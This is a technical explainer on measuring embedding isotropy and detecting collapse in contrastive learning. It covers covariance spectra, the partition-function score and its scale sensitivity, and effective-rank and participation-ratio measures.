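# Embedding isotropy: how it is measured and what it says about collapse in contrastive learning

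## What isotropy and collapse mean for a set of embeddings

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a trained network assigns to an input, such as a photograph, a word or a sentence. Other programs then use the vectors in place of the inputs. For example, a search engine ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, and a classifier draws boundaries between regions of the vector space. A set of embeddings is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction. Researchers are interested in isotropy because training sometimes produces embeddings that vary little or not at all in many directions, a failure called collapse, and an isotropy score seems to be a way to detect it with little computation and no labels.

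### The covariance matrix and its spectrum

Take $N$ inputs and a network that outputs $d$ numbers for each. The embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_N$, stacked as rows, make up the embedding matrix $Z$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Their mean is $\bar z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$. Subtracting it from every row of $Z$ gives the centered matrix $Z_0$, and the covariance matrix of the embeddings is

$$C=\frac{Z_0^\top Z_0}{N} .$$

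The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. The variance of the embeddings along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are $d$ perpendicular directions along which the embeddings' components are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum, and they add up to the total variance.

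Many papers report singular values instead of eigenvalues, and how to interpret them depends on which matrix was used. If the mean is first subtracted from every row of $Z$, the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the centered matrix satisfy $\lambda_k=\sigma_k^2/N$, so they carry the same information on a square-root scale. Without the subtraction, $Z^\top Z/N=C+\bar z\bar z^\top$, and a large mean alone can produce one huge singular value. The singular values of $C$ are its eigenvalues.

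With $d=2$, the embeddings are points in a plane. A disc of points has two equal eigenvalues. Stretching the disc to twice its width in one direction gives an ellipse with eigenvalues in the ratio 4 to 1, because variance grows with the square of length. Flattening it to a line makes one eigenvalue zero. Whether the embeddings count as isotropic or collapsed also depends on the dimension of the surrounding space, since the same disc in three dimensions has a third eigenvalue of zero.

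### Isotropy, and two properties that pass for it

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, call a distribution isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix:

$$C=\lambda I,\qquad \lambda>0 .$$

Equivalently, $u^\top C u$ has the same value for every unit vector $u$. (Probability textbooks often define isotropy as $C=I$, but here the overall scale is free.) Translating, rotating or uniformly scaling the cloud doesn't affect its isotropy. Isotropy also doesn't measure information, because whenever $C$ is invertible, the map $z\mapsto C^{-1/2}(z-\bar z)$ makes the cloud isotropic, and the inverse map restores the original exactly.

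Papers do not always use this definition. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) requires the vectors to be "uniformly distributed in all directions", which is a stronger condition if taken literally. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) notes that "isotropy" refers to two related but distinct properties, and measures one of them by average cosine similarity, where cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is divided by its length. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses average cosine similarity to measure how concentrated the embeddings are and a separate score for isotropy. Four clouds of points in the plane show how one property can hold without another.

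| Cloud | Zero mean | Isotropic | Covers the unit circle evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, even ring of points on the unit circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Three equally spaced points on the circle | yes | yes | no |
| Two opposite points on the circle | yes | no | no |
| Round disc centred far from the origin | no | yes | no |

In an older usage, "anisotropy" means that all embeddings share a direction, as they do in the disc in the last row. If the disc has a standard deviation of 1 each way and its centre is 10 units from the origin, two random points in it have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though the variance is even. Real embeddings can also be centred far from the origin. Rudman and colleagues found that the mean vector of the language model GPT-2 has entries from about −32 to 198. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction and does not change $C$.

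Uniform coverage is stricter than isotropy. Unit vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere have mean zero and $C=I/d$, so they are isotropic, but isotropic vectors need not cover the sphere evenly, because isotropy only constrains averages of products of coordinates. Three equally spaced points on a circle are isotropic, and so are 129 suitably placed points in 128 dimensions. A zero mean guarantees even less. The average dot product over all pairs equals $\|\bar z\|^2$, so any distribution with zero mean minimises it, including one split equally between two opposite points. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give this as the reason their measure of uniformity cannot be an average of dot products.

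### What the training losses pull together and push apart

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, an image method with the parts that most contrastive systems share. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch by cropping, shifting colours and blurring. The encoder $f$, a large network, turns a view $x$ into a vector $h=f(x)$ of 2,048 numbers. A small network, the projector $g$, then turns $h$ into a vector $z=g(h)$ of 128 numbers, and the loss compares the $z$ vectors. After training, the user discards the projector and keeps $h$.

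So "the embeddings" of such a model can mean either of two sets of vectors, which may be distributed differently. When Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each, $h$ did better by more than 10%. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes embeddings that collapse into part of their space after the projector but not before it. An isotropy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researcher measured it before or after the projector.

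Before comparing two $z$ vectors, the loss scales each to length one, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. Wang and Isola explain that without this step, the network could make the loss arbitrarily sharp by lengthening every vector. Scaling also makes the total variance equal to $1-\|\bar z\|^2$, where $\bar z$ is the mean vector, so little variance remains when the vectors share a strong common direction.

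The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as the cross-entropy of a guessing task: pick the one true match out of a set of random samples. In the form that SimCLR uses, the loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_i^{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{i^+}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

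where $i^+$ is the other view of the same image and $a$ runs over every other view in the batch. The numerator pulls the two views together. The denominator pushes $z_i$ away from everything else, including views of other images that happen to show the same kind of object. With 8,192 images in a batch, each view has one match and 16,382 views to repel.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how the repulsion is divided among the unrelated views. If one has a similarity of 0.9 to $z_i$ and another has 0.5, the nearer one weighs about 1.5 times as much in the denominator at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.1$ it weighs about 55 times as much, and nearly all the repulsion goes to close neighbours. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A linear classifier on the encoder's output reached 64.4% accuracy with $\tau=0.1$, against 59.7% with 0.05 and 58.0%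 with 1. When they dropped the scaling to unit length, accuracy fell to about 57%, even though the network got better at the guessing task.

Cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss, compares no embeddings with each other. It works with a learned weight vector $w_l$ for each of $K$ classes. For input $i$ with label $y_i$, and leaving out constant terms,

$$\ell_i^{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot h_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(w_l\cdot h_i)} .$$

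This pulls $h_i$ towards the weight vector of its own class and pushes it away from the other weight vectors. The embeddings of two inputs with the same label move closer together only because both are pulled towards the same $w$.

Supervised contrastive loss puts the labels into the contrastive form. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, let every view with the same label count as a match:

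$$\ell_i^{\text{SupCon}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other views in the batch that share the label of $i$. If no two images in the batch share a label, $P(i)$ holds only the second view of the same image and the formula turns back into InfoNCE. Otherwise the two losses treat some pairs in opposite ways. Given photographs of two different dogs, InfoNCE pushes their embeddings apart, while supervised contrastive loss pulls them together if both carry the label "dog".

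### Complete, dimensional and class collapse

A loss that only pulls views of the same image together has a trivial solution, which is to give every input the same embedding. This is complete collapse, with $C=0$. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced it deliberately by training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a loss that minimised only the squared distance between two views. They gave the projector two outputs so that they could plot the result, and all the images landed on a single point. When they then forced each output to have unit variance within a batch, the points spread out, but only along a line.

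The line is an example of dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings differ but lie in, or close to, a subspace smaller than the space available. Some eigenvalues of $C$ are then zero or nearly so. Only when Hua and colleagues also removed the correlation between the two outputs did the points fill the plane. They repeated the comparison with 128 outputs, judging each version by a linear classifier on the learned representation:

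| Constraint on the 128 outputs | Average standard deviation | Average correlation strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 | 35.44% |
| Unit variance for each output | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.85% |
| Unit variance, correlations removed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.41% |

In the middle row every coordinate has the same variance, but the cloud is nearly a line. A correlation of 0.99 between every pair of 128 such coordinates would put about 126.7 of the 128 units of variance on a single direction. The test for isotropy is therefore whether the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal, since checking each coordinate separately misses these correlations. A loss that pushes embeddings apart does not guarantee isotropy either. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found singular values near zero in SimCLR,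 which uses such a loss.

Class collapse occurs when all inputs with the same label receive the same embedding, so defining it requires labels. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) identify it by a within-class variance of zero and warn that it erases differences a later task may need. For example, if a network maps every dog to the same point, its embeddings can't be used to distinguish breeds.

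An isotropy score is best suited to detecting dimensional collapse, because empty directions make $C$ differ from a multiple of the identity. Even a perfect measure needs a large enough sample, though. $N$ embeddings can span at most $N-1$ dimensions around their mean, so 100 embeddings will look collapsed in a 128-dimensional space even if the network uses all 128 dimensions.

Such a score cannot detect complete collapse. When $C=0$ there is no variance to compare, and Rudman and colleagues exclude the single point from their definition. The score can also mislead before collapse is complete, because a round cloud that shrinks to a hundredth of its size stays exactly as isotropic as it was, even though its total variance drops sharply.

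Whether the isotropy score reveals class collapse depends on the number of classes. $C$ is the sum of the covariance within classes, which is zero after collapse, and the covariance of the class means. The means of $K$ classes span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so ten collapsed classes in 128 dimensions leave at least 119 eigenvalues at zero. The score will be low, but dimensional collapse from any other cause can lower it in the same way. With 129 classes of equal size, each class can collapse to a different corner of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Then $C=I/128$, so the embeddings are perfectly isotropic even though every class has collapsed. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that this arrangement is optimal for both supervised losses under mild assumptions.

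### A running example: 32 of 128 dimensions

We can compare the scores on two idealised sets of embeddings, each with a very large number of unit vectors in 128 dimensions, the size of SimCLR's projector output. The full set covers the whole unit sphere evenly. The partial set evenly covers only the unit sphere of a 32-dimensional subspace.

| | Full set | Partial set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
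| Total variance | 1 | 1 |
| Non-zero eigenvalues of $C$ | 128, each $1/128\approx0.008$ | 32, each $1/32\approx0.031$ |
| Zero eigenvalues of $C$ | 0 | 96 |

The partial set shows dimensional collapse because it is isotropic within a 32-dimensional subspace and has no variance in the other 96 dimensions. The subspace need not line up with the coordinate axes. After a suitable rotation, all 128 coordinates of the partial set have the same variance as those of the full set, and only the correlations between them reveal the missing dimensions. A good score should differ between the two sets, and ideally its value for the partial set should be related to 32/128, the fraction of dimensions that set occupies.

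Researchers disagree about whether the partial set is any worse to work with. Some see isotropy as a sign of a healthy representation, and *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* calls it desirable for arguably any vector representation of data. Others hold that useful representations need not be isotropic. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and so works against linear classification, although the 129 collapsed classes are an exception to this claim. The two views differ on how contrastive and supervised objectives affect the spread of embeddings, and on whether an isotropy score predicts how well the embeddings work.

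## Estimating isotropy with a partition function

The partition score is one way to test whether a set of vectors favours some directions. It sums the exponential of every vector's component along a given direction, then measures how much that sum changes from one direction to another. The sum comes from a theory of word embeddings, in which it is used to turn word scores into probabilities.

### The random-walk model

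Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, set out to explain why the dot product of two word vectors tracks how often the words occur near each other. In their model, a unit vector $c$ represents what a text is about at a given moment. Each word $w$ in a vocabulary of $N$ words has a fixed vector $v_w$ with $d$ coordinates, and the model emits $w$ with probability

$$\Pr(w\mid c)=\frac{\exp(c\cdot v_w)}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_{w}\exp(c\cdot v_w).$$

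Then $c$ takes a small random step, and the model emits the next word. $Z(c)$ is the partition function, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. (It has nothing to do with the embedding matrix $Z$ of the previous section. Here $V$ stands for the matrix whose rows are the word vectors.)

The partition function is a nuisance in this theory because it runs over the whole vocabulary and changes with $c$. Arora and colleagues get rid of it by assuming isotropy. They take each word vector to be $v=s\hat v$, where $\hat v$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance and $s$ is a random, bounded scaling factor. Their Lemma 2.1 then gives a constant $Z$ such that, for a direction $c$ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere,

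$$(1-\epsilon)Z\le Z(c)\le(1+\epsilon)Z$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, and $\delta$ shrinks faster than any power of $N$.

The proof has two steps. First, for a fixed $c$, $Z(c)$ is a sum of $N$ independent terms, so it is close to its expected value. Proving this takes some work because the exponential of a Gaussian variable has a heavy tail. Second, the expected value is the same for every unit vector $c$. Given $s$, the product $c\cdot v$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, so the expectation is $N$ times the average of $\exp(s^2/2)$, which does not depend on $c$.

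When $Z(c)$ is constant, the dot product $v_w\cdot v_{w'}/d$ approximates the pointwise mutual information of two words, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This derivation assumes isotropy but does not show that isotropic vectors work better. Arora and colleagues point out that the derivation needs only a nearly constant $Z(c)$ for almost all $c$ and singular values like those of a random matrix, and that both are compatible with clusters among the words.

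To check the lemma, they trained vectors on Wikipedia and computed $Z(c)$ for 1,000 random directions. Most values were between 0.9 and 1.1 times the mean. But random directions are a weak test in a high-dimensional space. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.06, so 1,000 random directions are unlikely to include one close to a single direction where $Z(c)$ is far from the mean.

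These vectors do have an exceptional direction. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) reports that their average length is 2.27 and their mean vector has length 0.70. Because the exponential function is convex, $Z(c)\ge N\exp(c\cdot\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the mean vector. At the scale Arora and colleagues used for $c$, this makes $Z$ at least $3.4N$ in the direction of the mean, while its typical value is close to $N$. The lemma's conclusion can therefore hold for nearly all directions even if $Z$ is far from its typical value in a few.

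### From the lemma to a score

Mu and Viswanath turned the lemma into a measure by comparing the extremes:

$$I=\frac{\min_{\|c\|=1}Z(c)}{\max_{\|c\|=1}Z(c)} .$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when $Z(c)$ is the same in every direction. It is stricter than the lemma because a single direction with an unusually large or small $Z(c)$ can lower it.

Expanding the exponential shows which properties of the cloud affect the score:

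$$Z(c)=N+N\,c\cdot\bar v+\tfrac12\,c^\top V^\top V c+\dots$$

If we keep only the first two terms, $Z$ is largest when $c$ points along the mean and smallest when it points the opposite way, so

$$I\approx\frac{1-\|\bar v\|}{1+\|\bar v\|} .$$

At first order, then, the score depends on the mean and on nothing else. Adding the third term brings in the smallest and largest singular values of $V$:

$$I\approx\frac{N-N\|\bar v\|+\tfrac12\sigma_{\min}^2}{N+N\|\bar v\|+\tfrac12\sigma_{\max}^2} .$$

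Mu and Viswanath call these approximations very coarse. The first becomes negative when the mean vector is longer than 1, and the second optimises its two terms separately, although the same $c$ may not be best for both. Still, the second-order expression equals 1 only if the mean is zero and all singular values are equal, which together make the covariance matrix a multiple of the identity. To this order, the score therefore depends on both isotropy and a zero mean.

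For a large Gaussian cloud there is an exact answer, which is useful for checking claims about the score. With covariance matrix $C$, $Z(c)=N\exp(c\cdot\bar v+\tfrac12c^\top Cc)$. If the mean is zero,

$$I=\exp\left(-\tfrac12(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C$. If instead the cloud is isotropic but off-centre, $I=\exp(-2\|\bar v\|)$.

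For real embeddings nobody has a formula for the extremes, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Mu and Viswanath evaluate $Z$ only at the $d$ eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, and take the smallest and largest of those values. (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, pair this estimate with a second measure, the spread of $Z$ over the eigenvectors, for which lower means more isotropic.)

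Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2023) prove in *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks* that any such shortcut gives an upper bound on the score, because a finite set of directions can miss the true minimum and maximum but cannot go beyond them. The lower of two estimates for the same cloud is therefore more accurate. They used this to compare eigenvectors with random directions. Random directions did better on most of their low-dimensional examples, where a sample covers the circle or sphere well. On a database of crystal structures described by many chemical features, eigenvectors gave 0.180 and random directions 0.682, so the random sample had missed most of the anisotropy.

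### Removing the mean and the top directions

Mu and Viswanath wanted the score to support a method for improving word vectors. In every set they examined, the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the vectors. After they subtracted the mean, much of what remained lay in a few directions, roughly 10 out of 300. Their method subtracts the mean, finds the principal components (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) and deletes each vector's component along the top $D$ of them. As a rule of thumb, they set $D$ to about $d/100$. Ordinary dimension reduction instead deletes the weakest directions.

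They applied it to two popular sets of 300-dimensional vectors: word2vec trained on Google News ($D=3$) and GloVe trained on web pages ($D=2$). The word-similarity row below averages results on seven datasets. Each result is the rank correlation (times 100) between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings. Sentence similarity is also a correlation with human judgments, and the analogy figures are percentages correct.

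| | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition score, estimated | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.6 |
| Word similarity | 60.7 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 60.9 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 56.8 |
| Word analogies | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |

The average gain in word similarity over both sets is 1.7 points. Scores improved in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons. The exception was GloVe on RG65, a set of 65 word pairs, where the correlation fell from 76.96 to 74.36. Performance on analogies hardly changed. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting word vectors from each other, which already cancels much of the shared part. They also fed the vectors to four kinds of neural network on five text-classification tasks, and the processed vectors did better in 34 of 40 comparisons. For these tasks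 they let $D$ vary from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, which favours the processed vectors.

GloVe had the lower score and gained more, which fits the idea that isotropy helps. But Mu and Viswanath found that the top components largely encode word frequency, so deleting them also removes information that would distort similarity whatever the shape of the cloud. The processed vectors are also not strictly isotropic, because they have no variance in the two or three deleted directions, which is a small dimensional collapse. The score still rises because shortening the cloud's longest axes affects it more than flattening a few directions.

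### The mean, the scale and rotations

The off-centre Gaussian shows how strongly the mean affects the score. In making the case for their own measure, IsoScore, Rudman and colleagues tested this on 10-dimensional Gaussian clouds with identity covariance, raising every coordinate of the mean together from 0 to 20. By the exact formula, the score already falls to about 0.002 when each coordinate is 1, although the variance is equal in every direction.

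Rudman and colleagues also object that subtracting the mean pushes the score artificially towards 1. This happens only if the variances are small. One of their test clouds has zero mean but an estimated score of 0.445.

The mean also provides a check on the starting scores in the table. The word2vec mean has length 0.69, so by the convexity argument the largest value of $Z$ is at least $e^{0.69}N$, or about $2N$. The smallest value cannot exceed the average over all directions, which is only about 1% above $N$ for word2vec's 300-dimensional vectors. The true score is therefore at most about 0.5, so the reported 0.7 is too high. The GloVe mean has length 3.15, and the same reasoning puts its true score below about 0.05, where Mu and Viswanath report 0.065. A search over a few hundred eigenvectors would produce overestimates like these.

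A less obvious problem is that the score changes with the scale of the vectors. In the formula for a centred Gaussian, it depends on the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, whereas isotropy depends on their ratio. A cloud with variances 1.8 and 0.2 scores $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45. Doubling the length of every vector raises the variances to 7.2 and 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.04, while dividing every length by ten raises the score to 0.99, although neither changes the cloud's shape. A cloud that shrinks to a point at the origin scores 1, the same as a perfectly isotropic cloud, so the score can fail to detect complete collapse.

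This undermines the comparison between word2vec and GloVe. GloVe vectors have an average length of 8.30, against 2.04 for word2vec, while the length of the mean vector is a similar fraction of that average in both, at 38% for GloVe and 34% for word2vec. Shrinking the GloVe vectors to word2vec's average length would raise the ceiling on their score before processing from about 0.05 to 0.46, close to the 0.5 for word2vec. If we treat the processed vectors as roughly Gaussian, the same rescaling would raise GloVe's score after processing from 0.6 to about 0.97, matching word2vec. Most of the apparent gap in isotropy therefore comes from the difference in length. Arora and colleagues had guarded against this by setting the length of $c$ to 4 divided by the average length of the word vectors, but Mu and Viswanath fixed it at 1.

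Rotations should make no difference. If a rotation $R$ turns every $v$ into $Rv$, then $(Rc)\cdot(Rv)=c\cdot v$, so the rotated cloud has the same value of $Z$ at $Rc$ as the original had at $c$. The minimum and maximum over the whole sphere stay the same. The eigenvectors turn with the cloud too, except that each is defined only up to its sign, and software may return $u$ for one cloud and $-Ru$ for its rotated copy. When the mean is not zero, $Z(u)$ and $Z(-u)$ can differ widely, so the estimate can change for no good reason. For an isotropic Gaussian with a large mean, trying only one sign gives the square root of the true score. Evaluating $Z$ at both $u$ and $-u$ for every eigenvector removes the ambiguity for twice the computation. (If several eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are arbitrary as well, and both signs are not enough.)

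Rudman and colleagues nevertheless found that rotating the data changed the estimate. They sampled 100,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian with zero mean, unit variances and a correlation of 0.8. The estimate was 0.445 for the original points, 0.673 after a 120° rotation and 0.669 after a 240° rotation. They accept that rotation would not change the true score, and they conclude that the eigenvector version depends too strongly on the basis. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) repeats this criticism.

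Arbitrary eigenvector signs cannot explain these numbers, because a Gaussian with zero mean is symmetric and $Z(u)=Z(-u)$. The eigenvalues of this cloud are 1.8 and 0.2, so the correct score is the 0.449 calculated above, in every orientation. The value 0.67 is $e^{-0.4}$, the ratio at two perpendicular directions 30° away from the eigenvectors. A program that mistakenly read the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of the columns could pick the correct directions before the rotation and these directions after a turn of 120° or 240°. The published numbers fit that explanation but do not prove it. Either way, they are not evidence that a correctly computed estimate depends on rotation.

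### Scores for unit-length embeddings

Contrastive methods compare embeddings of length 1, which fixes the scale but also limits how low the score can go. If unit vectors also have zero mean, $Z(c)$ is at least $N$ by convexity. It is at most $N\cosh(1)$, because the exponential curve between −1 and 1 lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. The score of any centred set of unit vectors is therefore at least $1/\cosh(1)$, or about 0.65. A set split equally between two opposite points has this minimum score, even though it has collapsed onto a line. Without centring, the minimum is $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, which occurs when every embedding is the same unit vector.

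The partial set of the running example fills 32 of 128 dimensions. For a direction $c$ perpendicular to its subspace, every product $c\cdot v$ is zero and $Z(c)=N$. For a direction inside a filled subspace of $k$ dimensions, with all vectors stretched to length $s$, the average of the exponentials is

$$\frac{Z(c)}{N}=1+\frac{s^2}{2k}+\frac{s^4}{8k(k+2)}+\dots$$

With $k=32$ and $s=1$, this comes to $1+0.0156+0.0001$, so the score is $1/1.0157$, or 0.985. The score is within 2% of its maximum even though three quarters of the dimensions are empty.

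Making the vectors longer spreads the scores out. Multiplying the vectors by 10 has the same effect as dividing similarities by a temperature of 0.1, a common choice in the contrastive loss. The denominator of that loss is itself a partition function.

| Dimensions filled, out of 128 | Score at length 1 | Score at length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 127 | 0.996 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.992 | 0.46 |
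| 32 | 0.985 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.940 | 0.012 |
| 1 (two opposite points) | 0.648 | 0.00009 |

At length 10 the score clearly distinguishes the partial set, but it is still a poor measure of how many dimensions are filled. Losing one dimension out of 128 lowers the score by about a third, because a single empty direction is enough to set the minimum. Once one direction is empty, the size of the surrounding space no longer affects the score, so a filled 32-dimensional subspace scores 0.22 whether the space has 33 dimensions or 1,000.

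With longer vectors, the score also depends on more than the covariance. Three equally spaced points on a circle are isotropic, yet they score 0.93 at length 1 and 0.013 at length 10, because $Z$ is much larger towards a point than between two of them. The same effect makes the true score depend on the number of embeddings. At length 10, one embedding adds $e^{10}$, about 22,000, to $Z$ in its own direction. For 10,000 embeddings drawn evenly from the 128-dimensional sphere, $Z$ is about 15,000 in a typical direction and about 37,000 towards any one of the embeddings. The true score of this sample is at most about 0.4, although the distribution it was drawn from would score 1. Eigenvectors rarely point straight at an embedding, so the usual estimate misses these larger values.

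Two partition scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers treated the mean in the same way, gave the vectors the same average length or temperature, searched the same kind of directions, including both signs of each, and used samples of the same size. Durdy and colleagues meet the first two conditions by subtracting the mean and dividing by the average distance from it. But this sets the average length to 1, and at that length the scores bunch near the maximum, so the differences they treat as notable are only about 0.001.

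## Estimating isotropy from singular values

Isotropy requires all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $C$ to be equal, so the most direct test is to compute them. Most papers then reduce these $d$ eigenvalues to a single number, which depends heavily on the summary they choose. For one spectrum below, three common summaries give dimension counts of 4, 23 and 114.

### Reading the sorted spectrum

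The usual plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest on a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal ratios, which suits isotropy because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. Multiplying every embedding by the same number shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape.

An isotropic cloud gives a horizontal line. The partial set of the running example, which evenly fills 32 of 128 dimensions, gives a horizontal line of 32 points followed by a sharp drop. A cloud with one dominant direction gives a single high point followed by a lower plateau. If the curve slopes down gradually, there is no natural place to stop counting dimensions, so a numerical summary is useful.

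Computers rarely return an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In single precision, which carries about seven significant digits, an empty direction typically appears with an eigenvalue around $10^{-7}$ times the largest, and differences below that level are rounding error. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance has a hundredth of the largest singular value of the centred embedding matrix, so on a log scale, a plot of those singular values falls only half as far as a plot of the eigenvalues.

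### Condition number and variance explained

The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$. It equals 1 for an isotropic cloud and is infinite if the cloud has zero variance in any direction. Because it depends only on these two eigenvalues, it cannot distinguish a cloud that has lost one of its 128 dimensions from one that has lost 96.

The fraction of variance explained by the top $k$ components is $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)/\sum_i\lambda_i$. For an isotropic cloud this is $k/d$, and a higher value means variance is concentrated. The researcher has to choose $k$, and the result does not depend on how variance is distributed within the top $k$. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1, 1 and of 3, 3, 1, 1 both give 75% at $k=2$.

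### Effective rank and participation ratio

A different approach is to ask how many equally important dimensions would match the spectrum. Del Giudice (2020) calls this number the effective dimensionality: the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. It need not be a whole number. The two standard versions both start from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $p_k=\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$:

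$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}=\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. The participation ratio (PR) is the reciprocal of $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is the probability that two random draws, made in proportion to variance, pick the same eigenvector. If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is $\ln m$ and the probability is $1/m$, so both measures equal $m$.

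For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75\ln2$, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75}=3.36$. The participation ratio is $8^2/(16+4+1+1)=64/22=2.91$.

Both are smoother than the ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero eigenvalues. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that one more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely moves the participation ratio. The participation ratio also takes little compute, because it can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) writes it as $\mathrm{tr}(C)^2/\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$.

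The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which makes small shares count for very little, while the entropy in the effective rank gives them more weight. The two measures can therefore differ widely when many weak directions together hold a lot of variance. If one direction has half the variance and 127 others split the rest equally, the participation ratio is 3.97 and the effective rank is 22.5.

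### Two conventions for effective rank

The effective rank comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli wanted a real-valued version of the rank that standard numerical methods could minimise. They defined it for any non-zero matrix $A$ from its singular values $\sigma_k$ in place of the eigenvalues, with $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_i\sigma_i$. They also proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it doesn't change when the matrix is rescaled or rotated.

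The definition does not specify which matrix to use. The covariance matrix gives the formula above, while the centred embedding matrix replaces $\lambda_k$ with $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, this replacement raises the effective rank from 3.36 to 3.83.

Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the embedding matrix never gives a lower effective rank than the covariance matrix, and it can give a much higher one. If faint noise gives each of the 96 empty directions in the partial set a thousandth of the variance of a filled one, the effective rank is 32.8 from the covariance matrix and 47.3 from the embedding matrix. For the cloud with one dominant direction, the figures are 22.5 and 113.5.

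Both conventions are in use. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the embedding matrix to track collapse in networks that learn by predicting the embedding of one part of an input from another part. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the weight matrix that turns a language model's internal vectors into scores for each word, and divides the result by the largest possible value. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses the covariance matrix.

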